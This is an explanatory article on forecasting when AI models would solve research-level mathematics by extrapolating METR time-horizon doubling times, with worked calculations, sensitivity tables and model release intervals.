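# Extrapolating AI doubling times to predict when models would solve research-level mathematics

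## What is extrapolated, and what counts as research-level mathematics

In 2025 mathematicians, AI companies and forecasters wanted to know when AI models would be able to do research mathematics. By late 2026 AI systems had solved many open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with what happened. Open problems are published, unanswered questions.

Many people used extrapolation to predict when models would solve research-level mathematics. They measured how fast models had been improving at some kind of task and assumed that the rate would hold until models could do something harder. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy made a crude extrapolation in 2020. Computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so he expected them to overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui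 He (2026) recalls that colleagues took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, but he now considers Szegedy's date too cautious. Later forecasters had better data, but they still needed a rate of improvement and a target.

### The rate

The rate usually comes from a measure called the *time horizon*: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, worked the measure out at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. They timed professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, ran each model on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for the probability $p$ that the model completes a task which takes a person time $t$:

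$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, $\beta$ sets its steepness, and $h$ is the time horizon. When a task takes a person exactly $h$, the term in brackets is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. The estimated horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for its o3 (2025).

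A model's time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. When AI agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person does in two hours. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Solving them all doesn't show that a model can sustain a single argument that would take a person a thousand hours, or about six months of full-time work. All these figures come from software and related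 fields, and a model's horizon in mathematics could be quite different.

The *reliability level* is the success rate that defines a time horizon, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would cut o3's 50% horizon of 110 minutes to about 18 to 28 minutes.

The *doubling time* is the calendar time in which a capability measure, usually the time horizon, doubles. Kwa and colleagues estimate it at 207 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025. The estimate depends on which years are included in the fit. On METR's updated task set, the doubling time is 196 days for 2019–2025 but 131 days for the period since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 131-day figure.

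Some forecasters measure time in model generations instead of days. A *generation* is the step from one release to the next in a developer's series of models, such as OpenAI's move from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The *release interval* is the time between consecutive releases, so a developer that releases new models in March and September has a release interval of six months.

Developers also have models internally for some time before the public can use them, a delay known as the *release lag*. For example, Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten open problems from Astra, a model it had not yet released. Kwa and colleagues date each model by its first public announcement, so a trend line through those dates shows when the public hears of a capability, and the developer may have had it for months.

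### The target

People use "research-level mathematics" to mean very different things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses it for problems whose authors already know the answers. First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, uses it for small results from their own unpublished papers. A newspaper reader would probably think of the Riemann hypothesis. These targets can be roughly ordered by difficulty, and forecasters have to say which one they mean.

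School competition problems are at the bottom. In a well-known one from the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad, $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers such that $ab+1$ divides $a^2+b^2$, and the contestant must prove that the quotient is a perfect square. Such problems can be very hard, but Liu points out that contestants know the syllabus is fixed and a solution exists, and they can train on a large archive of old problems. A solution runs to a few pages and needs only standard school theorems. In July 2025 a model from Google DeepMind (2025) wrote its olympiad proofs within the contest's 4.5-hour limit and reached the gold-medal standard.

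The next category is research-style problems with known answers. A *known-answer benchmark* is a test set of problems that people have already solved, so answers can be marked. Among these, most forecasters watched Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Its easier tiers run from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reserves the label "research-level" for Tier 4. One public sample problem, by the number theorist Ken Ono, defines two functions on the complex plane, asks for the smallest prime that meets four conditions, and uses that prime in a limit. The final answer is a single whole number of about seventy digits, so it can be marked without reading a proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes people several hours and the hardest take several days, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4* says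 Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks.

Lemmas from unpublished papers are closer to mathematicians' everyday work. A lemma is a result proved on the way to a larger theorem. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) collected ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already answered each one in about five pages or less, and the answers had never been on the internet. One question concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. If every vertex is given a number, each edge has a squared difference between the numbers at its ends, and these can be added up over the whole graph. A set of vertices is "$\epsilon$-light" if, whatever the numbers, the edges inside the set contribute at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the total. The question is whether there is a positive constant $c$ such that every graph has an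 $\epsilon$-light set containing at least $c\epsilon$ of its vertices. The answer has to be a proof, and an expert has to read it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that many of their questions would not merit publication alone, and guess that a typical mathematician might pose and answer a few like them in a year.

Minor open problems have no known answer, and the usual source is the list of several hundred questions that Paul Erdős left behind. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 of them. The paper also gives a similar question from number theory: if the divisors of a whole number are listed in order, is it true for almost all whole numbers that the count of neighbouring pairs with no common factor other than 1 far outgrows the count of distinct primes dividing the number?

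The age of an open problem is not a reliable sign of its difficulty. Most of the problems that Aletheia solved were quite elementary, though they had been open for decades. One, posed in 1980, was nearly identical to a problem in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, which puts it at the lowest level of difficulty. Often, it seems, nobody had tried very hard to solve them. Epoch AI's collection of open problems has an entry rule that guards against this. According to *About FrontierMath*, even a "moderately interesting" problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it.

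Famous open problems are the ones that Epoch AI would class as breakthroughs, meaning that the typical mathematician would want to hear of a solution even if they worked in another field. One example is the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number grows only very slightly faster than $n$, and an OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Fame is an imperfect guide to what specialists care about, though. In July 2026, an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that works in three or more dimensions, but Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. It would therefore be hard to judge whether a forecast that named only "the Jacobian conjecture" had come true.

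The top level is running a research programme, which includes choosing the questions and building the theory needed to answer them. Abouzaid and colleagues think this is most of what matters in modern research. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which was possible only because William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a way of describing how such objects change. Liu similarly treats problem solving as one of six stages of research, alongside discovery, verification, understanding, communication and application.

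There is no agreed test for this level. Yang-Hui He and colleagues proposed one for part of it, making conjectures: the AI must produce the conjecture without human steering, people must be able to state it precisely, and it must be hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. Yang-Hui He judged that no major AI conjecture had passed this test by late 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) sets out several meanings of "autonomous discovery" itself. The term could mean that a system starts from all existing mathematics and goes beyond it, or that it starts from the foundations and has to rediscover the subject.

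A forecast date is meaningful only if the forecaster specifies the level of mathematics, because models can be at very different stages on different levels at once. In April 2026, well after models had reached olympiad gold, the best of them still scored under 10% on the research-level problems of *Riemann-Bench* (2026). Someone who had predicted that AI would "master mathematics" by that spring could have cited the olympiad results to claim success or the *Riemann-Bench* scores to concede failure.

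Besides naming the rung, a forecaster should state how often the model has to succeed. The *hit rate* is the share of attempted problems that a system solves. Aletheia autonomously solved four open questions out of 700 Erdős problems, a hit rate of about 0.6%. A model can therefore solve its first open problem long before it can solve half of them. A 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so someone who extrapolates it to "the length of an open problem" should expect the first successes before the projected date.

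Whether a forecast came true can depend on how much of the work the AI did. Feng and colleagues grade results on two scales, one for mathematical significance, from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough, and one for autonomy, from mainly human to essentially autonomous. In August 2026 a team working with AI solved a long-standing problem on Epoch AI's list, which asked for a polynomial whose symmetries form the finite group $M_{23}$. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI first recorded this as a human solution because the team could not clearly separate its own ideas from the AI's. A month later it created a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and suggested that anyone who needs a yes-or-no count should treat those as AI solutions.

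### Why mathematics

Forecasters could have asked the same questions about law or medicine, but mathematics is attractive partly because people can check the answers. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck says one reason to use mathematics as a yardstick is that its problems are clearly stated and nobody argues about whether a result is correct.

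Results are easiest to check at the lower levels of mathematical work. A program can instantly compare a seventy-digit number with the correct one. Programs can also test proposed solutions to some open problems, even though nobody knows a solution yet, and check proofs written in the formal language Lean. A proof in ordinary prose needs a referee, and mathematicians may take years to decide whether a new theory was worth building.

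Automatic checking also affects how fast models improve. Developers train models by rewarding answers that a program can confirm, which He lists as one cause of the recent jump in mathematical ability. So a doubling time measured on checkable problems may be too short for the parts of research that a program can't check.

The other attraction of mathematics is the wide range of time its problems take people. A sum takes a child seconds, an olympiad problem takes a gifted teenager an hour or two, and a research problem can occupy a mathematician on and off for decades. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, calls research mathematics one of the slowest of all human processes and argues that human time is therefore a critical measure of difficulty, citing METR's trend. Models have covered much of that range quickly. In 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of grade-school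 problems, compared with 60% for a group of children aged nine to twelve, and the researchers were delighted. Five years later OpenAI's models were solving open problems. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Mint that in 2021 he would have called this crazy, and that people are bad at internalising exponentials, "even people inside OpenAI".

The human time for an open problem is harder to define than for a software task. Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor now at OpenAI, solved a question in optimisation theory that had been open for 42 years. The Decoder reports that Ryu had already spent more than 40 hours on it alone, without success, and then needed twelve hours over three evenings with ChatGPT. Forty-two years is about 368,000 calendar hours, so a forecaster placing this problem on METR's scale has to decide whether its length is 368,000 hours, 40 hours or neither.

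## How a doubling time and a release interval give a date

Once a forecaster has estimated, even roughly, how long the target problem would take a person, they can calculate a date from that estimate, the best current model's time horizon and a doubling time.

### Counting doublings

Call the current horizon $h_0$ and the doubling time $d$. If the trend holds, the horizon after a time $t$ is

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

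The forecast date is when $h(t)$ reaches the target length $H$. Dividing $H$ by $h_0$ and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the number of doublings still needed, $n$. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait, $T$:

$$n = \log_2\frac{H}{h_0}, \qquad T = n \times d$$

In early 2025, a forum commenter guessed that models could do half of the maths tasks that take a person 30 minutes, chose 64-hour tasks as the target, and assumed a doubling time of six months. Sixty-four hours is 128, or $2^7$, times as long as 30 minutes, so models needed seven doublings. These would take three and a half years, which gives a date in the second half of 2028. A 128-hour target would have made the date only six months later.

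The current and target task lengths have to be in the same kind of hours. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to tasks that take a person a month, which they counted as 167 working hours. Someone who counted the month as 720 calendar hours would mistakenly add about two doublings, or more than a year at the paper's doubling time of 207 days.

The date also depends on where the extrapolation starts. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, or about 3.7 years at 207 days each. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so this gives the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate is later, mid-2029, because they extend a line fitted to all their models, and o3 lies above that line. A forecaster who starts from the newest record-holder assumes that its lead over the trend will last.

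The formula also assumes exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The *AI 2027* forecasters admit in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* that people have accused them of relying too much on such lines, but they still think a straight line is a great place to start. Another commenter in the early 2025 exchange thought the line would bend, because they expected the difficulty of an argument to grow exponentially with its number of steps. Models might then gain only about one extra reliable step every few months, so each doubling would take longer than the last and $T = n \times d$ would give dates that are too early. The evidence so far is against this. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers nine benchmarks, including two of competition mathematics, and found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

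The formula can also be rearranged as $d = T/n$ to give the doubling time that a prediction implies. The prediction-market question *Best AI time horizon by August 2026* starts from GPT-5's horizon of 2.28 hours in early August 2025. Reaching eight hours by the following August would require a doubling time of about seven months, and reaching 24 hours would require one of about 3.7 months.

### Counting generations

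For a forecaster who counts in generations, suppose that each one multiplies the horizon by $g$ and that the release interval is $c$ months. After $k$ generations the horizon is $h_0 g^k$ and $kc$ months have passed. The horizon has doubled when $g^k = 2$, which takes $k = \ln 2 / \ln g$ generations, so

$$d = c \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}$$

If the horizon doubles every generation, then $g = 2$, the logarithms cancel, and the doubling time $d$ equals the release interval $c$. A developer that releases a new generation every six months then has a six-month doubling time. With the same release interval, the doubling time is about ten months if each generation increases the horizon by 50% ($g = 1.5$), and three months if each generation quadruples it ($g = 4$).

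More frequent releases mean faster progress only if each release still brings the same gain, because a developer can also divide the same progress into smaller releases.

The gain from a single generation is a poor guide to $g$. When OpenAI released GPT-5, the forum user tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, compared its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which had come out a little under four months earlier. Those figures give a doubling time of between six and seven months. Kwa and colleagues give 110 minutes for o3, which would make the doubling time about a year. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out about three and a half months after GPT-5. That is a gain of 18%, which implies a doubling time of about 14 months. METR still called the result on-trend, because it fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month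 trend lines. METR's 95% interval for the new model's horizon, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, was also far wider than the gain.

The one advantage of counting generations is that it accounts for the wait between releases. Suppose a target is 2.2 doublings away, the horizon doubles every generation, and releases come every six months. The smooth formula gives 13 months. But the second new model, released at 12 months, falls short, so nobody outside the company sees the capability until the third comes out at 18 months.

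### Reliability, subject and release lag

Forecasters usually adjust the simple formula in three ways before they use it for mathematics.

The first is for reliability. A 50% horizon is too generous if the task demands consistent success, and the logistic curve behind the time horizon shows by how much. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the model reaches it on tasks of length $t$ where

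$$\beta \log_2\frac{h}{t} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon. METR puts the average steepness, $\beta$, at about 0.6 on its own task suite, which makes $\log_2(h/t)$ about 2.3 at 80% reliability. So the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, in the middle of the measured range of four to six. Requiring 80% reliability adds about 2.3 doublings to a forecast, or nine months at a four-month doubling time. The doubling time needn't change, because Kwa and colleagues found almost the same one for 80% horizons (204 days) as for 50% horizons (207 days).

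The next adjustment is for the subject, since models may be improving faster at mathematics than at software. METR estimated a doubling time of about three months on practice papers for the AIME, an American olympiad qualifier, though it warns that single-benchmark results are noisy. Strictly, a forecaster who uses a maths doubling time should also use a maths starting horizon.

Trend lines use the dates when models are announced, so they don't account for release lag, the time between a model being ready and its announcement. If the trend predicts that a publicly announced model will reach the required capability at date $T$, a company with a release lag of $L$ months would have that model at $T - L$.

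Estimates of the lag vary a lot. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used a median of 1.2 months, with a range from about a week to six months. METR allowed for 60 days when it projected OpenAI's progress from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It treated the model's measured horizon as if it had been reached 60 days earlier, which adds 60 days of growth to the projection for any later date. For a worst case, METR took the 97.5th percentile of its simulations, which gave a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The lag for OpenAI's olympiad model was longer than either estimate. In a July 2025 statement quoted on Redwood Research's blog, the company said it did not plan to release anything with that level of capability "for many months".

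### The olympiad calculation

Soon after OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), James Oofou, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued that METR's trend had made the result predictable. His calculation uses all three adjustments.

He started from o3's 80% horizon, which was 20 minutes. He chose the 80% level because a gold medal took 35 of 42 points, or 83%, the equivalent of solving five of the six problems perfectly. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier, and he added six months because the olympiad model was still internal, making nine months of progress. METR's recent trend for software was one doubling about every four months. He shortened this to three for mathematics, where answers are easier to check. Nine months then gives three doublings, from 20 minutes to 160. Contestants get nine hours for six problems,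 or 90 minutes each, so a 160-minute horizon looked long enough.

Going from 20 minutes to 90 takes only 2.2 doublings, or six and a half months at his rate, so he had time to spare. Even the four-month doubling time for software would have been just fast enough. The six-month release lag mattered much more. Without it, there would have been time for only one doubling, to a horizon of 40 minutes.

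The 90-minute target was also a rough figure. It is the average time contestants are allowed per problem, and harder problems take longer. A near-identical comment in another thread, *thebayesian's shortform*, suggested 120 minutes for those, still under 160. Its writer at first found OpenAI's result "slightly surprising" but changed their mind after doing the calculation. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, put an olympiad problem at about 100 minutes for top humans. A horizon at the target length also doesn't guarantee a medal. A model with an independent 80% chance on each of six problems would solve at least five of them about two-thirds of the time.

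Other commenters objected. One was suspicious of the phrase "was predictable", because someone who already knows the answer can adjust the inputs until they produce it. Oofou replied that he had also predicted the result beforehand, using METR's research. That would be a good answer if his earlier forecast used the same inputs, since the lag and the three-month doubling time were both judgement calls.

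Another commenter doubted that anyone could map software horizons onto olympiad problems. Oofou asked what the issue was and added the premises he had left unstated: 80% horizons double about as fast as 50% horizons, and maths horizons are generally longer than software horizons and generally double faster. If he was right about mathematics, starting from software would, if anything, make his forecast too late. But the evidence for a faster rate came from contests like the AIME, which ask for numerical answers. It is weaker support for a faster rate on olympiad proofs, which OpenAI called hard to verify.

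The same commenter then repeated the calculation starting from Google's Deep Think, which had scored about 50% on the USAMO, the American national olympiad, on 20 May. Moving from 50% to 80% reliability takes about two doublings, or six months at Oofou's rate. This predicts gold in November, four months after it was achieved, even though the calculation starts from a proof-based maths contest and so doesn't extrapolate from software tasks to maths.

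There was also disagreement about how to date o3. One objector pointed out that an unreleased version from December 2024 had scored much higher on FrontierMath than the public version. If so, models were already better at mathematics than the 20-minute figure suggested, and had improved less since. A reply in *thebayesian's shortform* argued for a longer interval between the models. If OpenAI had created o3 eight or nine months before releasing it, and had finished the olympiad model only a month or two before the contest, then nearly a year separated the two, enough for almost four doublings. A forecaster can consistently count from release to release or from completion to completion, as long as they use the same basis throughout.

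The medal turned out to be a weak test. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any AI had solved. So a model could have won gold that year without the three doublings in Oofou's calculation.

Oofou later used the olympiad as evidence about METR's software trend. OpenAI staff had said that a public model of similar ability might arrive around the end of 2025. A doubling time of 3.45 months would give an 80% horizon of 98 minutes by that December, just over the olympiad's 90 minutes per problem, so he concluded that the gold medals fit that trend. But in November METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon on software tasks at about 30 minutes, with an upper limit of 80. The olympiad result, which his method had got right, did not show how fast software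 horizons were growing.

In the original thread, Oofou also applied the method to replacing AI researchers. He assumed that their tasks rarely take more than 200 hours, or 12,000 minutes, and that the current horizon was 180 minutes at 50% reliability. Reaching 12,000 minutes would take six doublings of three months each, which gives early 2027.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Oofou had made a longer-range forecast in spring 2025, before the olympiad. He started from a then-current horizon of 1.5 hours, assumed a four-month doubling time, and counted twenty months to the end of 2026. Twenty months allows five doublings, which gives a horizon of $1.5 \times 2^5 = 48$ hours.

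He thought the true figure might be more like 200 hours, because the doublings would get shorter as AI made the researchers who build it more productive and as each doubling became easier than the last. In his view, going from one year to ten takes very little new knowledge and skill compared with going from one minute to ten.

A forecaster can put this into the formula by making each doubling take a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before:

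$$T = d \times \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

For the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 200 in twenty months, starting with a four-month doubling time, each doubling has to take about 12% less time than the last. This is close to an assumption that Lifland and Jurkovic made in the same season. They gave a 40–45% chance that growth would be faster than exponential, and in that case modelled each doubling as 10% shorter than the last. With their 10%, Oofou's starting figures give about 143 hours after twenty months. At that rate, the total wait can never exceed ten times the first doubling time, so the formula gives an infinite horizon on a definite date. From Lifland and Jurkovic's starting value of 4.5 months, that happens in under four years.

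The first results did not support such a fast curve. tdko noted in August 2025 that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, while the faster-than-exponential line on the *AI 2027* graph showed four hours by the end of that year. Oofou still projected a horizon of roughly three days for December 2026, in the comment that used a doubling time of 3.45 months. He seems to have meant 24-hour days, because twenty months at that rate turns 1.5 hours into about 83 hours. By early 2026, some forecasters were finding that they had been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR employee who had published forecasts for the year on 14 January wrote that those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

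In spring 2025, Oofou forecast advanced artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026. He argued that a model that could do 200-hour tasks would amount to this, because such tasks require creative problem solving and scientific insight. He expected AI to automate knowledge work, the leading AI companies to be worth quadrillions of dollars, and the S&P 500 share index to reach the millions. He also predicted an explosion in robotics in 2027 and mind uploading in 2028.

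The formula $T = n \times d$ only gives a horizon on a certain kind of task, and each further step needs its own argument. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. One reason is that the horizon reflects what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours, which is much less than an experienced employee who knows the project could do. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR notes that earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It had also found little or no productivity gain for experienced open-source programmers using AI in early 2025, when models already had 50% horizons of about an hour.

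Claims about what models can do in mathematics should be judged separately from claims about their economic effects. A model with a 48-hour horizon in mathematics might solve open problems that take an expert a week, and universities might still employ as many mathematicians as before. Similarly, if share prices never come near Oofou's figures, that will not be evidence against his 48-hour horizon.

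## How much the date moves when the assumptions change

In $T = n \times d$, a disagreement about the doubling time usually moves the date further than one about the length of the target task. The table below starts from a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and extends it to a working month, roughly a working year and roughly ten working years. These dates are simple arithmetic rather than published forecasts, and they assume a constant doubling time.

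| Doubling time | 167 hours (6.8 doublings) | 2,000 hours (10.4 doublings) | 20,000 hours (13.7 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | December 2026 | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2027 | September 2028 | November 2029 |
| 7 months | April 2029 | May 2031 | April 2033 |

The doubling time for software is roughly seven months over the long run, a common estimate for recent software progress is four months, and Oofou assumed three months for mathematics.

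### Errors in task length and errors in the doubling time

In the three-month row, making the target 120 times as long delays the predicted date by 21 months. In the 2,000-hour column, lengthening the doubling time from three months to seven delays it by about three and a half years.

Task lengths have little effect on the predicted date because the formula uses their logarithm. If the starting horizon is ten times too high, or the target ten times too short, the forecast leaves out $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ doublings. Those doublings take 10 months if the doubling time is three months, 13 months if it is four months, and 23 months if it is seven months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defends its forecasts on the same grounds, noting that a tenfold measurement error would change the arrival time by only about two years.

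This helps less in mathematics, where the error could be far more than tenfold. The two possible lengths for Ryu's problem, 40 hours and 368,000 hours, are 13 doublings apart, which is more than four years at four months per doubling.

An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings. Adding one month to $d$ delays the 167-hour date by about 7 months, the 2,000-hour date by 10 and the 20,000-hour date by 14. So for the 20,000-hour target, mistaking a five-month doubling time for a four-month one shifts the date about as much as a tenfold error in task length.

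Even a well-measured doubling time leaves a wide range of dates. Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The dates predicted from the two ends of that interval are about 16 months apart if 6.8 doublings are needed, and 33 months apart if 13.7 are needed.

They are still more confident in the slope of their trend than in any one model's horizon. If their sample of tasks is easy for AI, they will overestimate every model's horizon by a similar factor, which hardly changes the slope. The slope is also the input that affects the predicted date most.

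Kwa and colleagues also tested how far the date for a 167-hour horizon moves when the data and methods change. They resampled the tasks, runs and models, varied the task weighting and curve fitting, and added noise to the human times, making 10,000 random changes in each test. The resulting 80% interval was about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. When they kept only the models from 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in late 2026 and 2027. This moved the central date about two years earlier, roughly the full width of the interval, but they have little confidence in the shorter trend because it rests on seven models. They say most of their real uncertainty is about future changes in the trend and whether it holds for real-world tasks, which the test leaves out.

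A forum post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, puts the same target at the end of 2027 with a four-month doubling time and at the end of 2029 with a seven-month one. These dates are similar to the table's but several months later, probably because the table starts from o3, which was ahead of the trend. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the post's dates by only a few months on the fast trend but by around a year on the slow one.

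*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending either line much past one working month. Beyond that, AI may be automating much of AI research, which would speed up progress, while limits on computing power might slow it down around 2030. Most open problems in mathematics probably take more than one working month, so the two right-hand columns of the table are much less reliable than the first.

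### A new starting point

Restarting the extrapolation from a single new model can change the forecast a lot. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The METR employee who writes Planned Obsolescence noted that the 2019–2025 trend would take this to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. After METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the employee raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

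The new starting point accounts for only part of that change. Going from 5 hours to 24 in eleven and a half months implies a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, 12 hours in February becomes a little under 50 hours by the end of December. Reaching 100 hours requires a doubling time of about three and a half months, so the forecaster had changed both the starting point and the doubling time after seeing one model.

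The horizon of Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months at a four-month doubling time. The problem has since grown worse. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a table restarted from a model released in late 2026 would have no dependable starting figure.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

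The table also assumes a constant doubling time. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in their faster-than-exponential case. With a first doubling of four months and the 2,000-hour target,

$$T = 4 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{10.4}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 27 \text{ months}$$

instead of 42. The date moves from September 2028 to July 2027, which is when the constant four-month rate reaches only 167 hours.

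Small changes in $r$, the ratio of each doubling time to the last, greatly change the wait over ten doublings. If each doubling time is 5% shorter than the last, the wait is 33 months. If each is 10% longer, the wait is 68 months, which puts the date in late 2030. Compared with a constant doubling time, 10% growth per doubling lengthens the wait by 26 months, while a 10% reduction shortens it by only 15.

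The target also matters even less if each doubling is shorter than the last. With $r = 0.9$, models go from 167 hours to 20,000 in about ten months, compared with 28 months at a constant rate. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in August 2028, a month before it would reach 2,000 hours at the constant rate. The infinite horizon should not be taken literally, but a forecaster who accepts this curve doesn't need to know whether an open problem would take one year of work or ten.

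Planned Obsolescence suggests that doubling times may be more likely to shrink for long tasks than for short ones. A month-long software project splits into pieces that several agents can work on at once, so an AI that can do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. But the same post gives a possible exception, a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough. If research problems are mostly like that, shrinking doubling times are a poor assumption for them.

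### Does releasing models more often bring the date forward?

Suppose the horizon doubles once per release, however long the developer takes between releases. Reaching the 2,000-hour target requires 10.4 doublings, and therefore 11 releases. That takes 22 months if releases come every two months, 44 months if they come every four, and 66 months if they come every six. Changing only the release interval moves the predicted date from February 2027 to October 2030.

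Now suppose that a doubling takes four months regardless of how often models are released. Models reach 2,000 hours after 41.5 months, but the public must wait for the next release. That release comes at 42 months if releases are two months apart and at 44 months if they are four months apart. If they are six months apart, it also comes at 42 months, because one happens to fall just after models reach the target. The wait is never longer than the interval between releases.

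Real developers are somewhere between these cases, and the evidence from 2026 is closer to the second. Mark Sullivan's *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), an Arabic version of a Fast Company article, counts flagship releases up to late September. Anthropic released one every 46 days in the first half of the year and one every 26 days in the second half. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. But the time between *completely new* flagships barely changed at either company, because many releases were cheaper or more specialised versions of an existing model. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that companies also time releases to protect market share and shape investors' expectations.

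Faster releases may, however, reflect faster improvement in the models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), attributes the faster releases to AI helping to build AI, and cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Any such speedup should also shorten the doubling time measured in days, which a forecaster can use directly without counting releases.

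### Actual release intervals

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which cover the ChatGPT and coding models, and its *Changelog*, which covers models that programmers use. The April 2025 date comes from AI News Today, and the last comes from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which took it from OpenAI's announcement.

| OpenAI model | Public release | Days since the previous row |
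|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | |
| GPT-5 | early August 2025 | about 110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | about 105 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The average interval was about 108 days between April and November 2025, and 57 days between February and November 2026. These averages depend on which models the list includes. It leaves out GPT-5-Codex, a coding variant from September 2025, and GPT-5.2, which came between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex. It also leaves out GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released on 22 September 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*).

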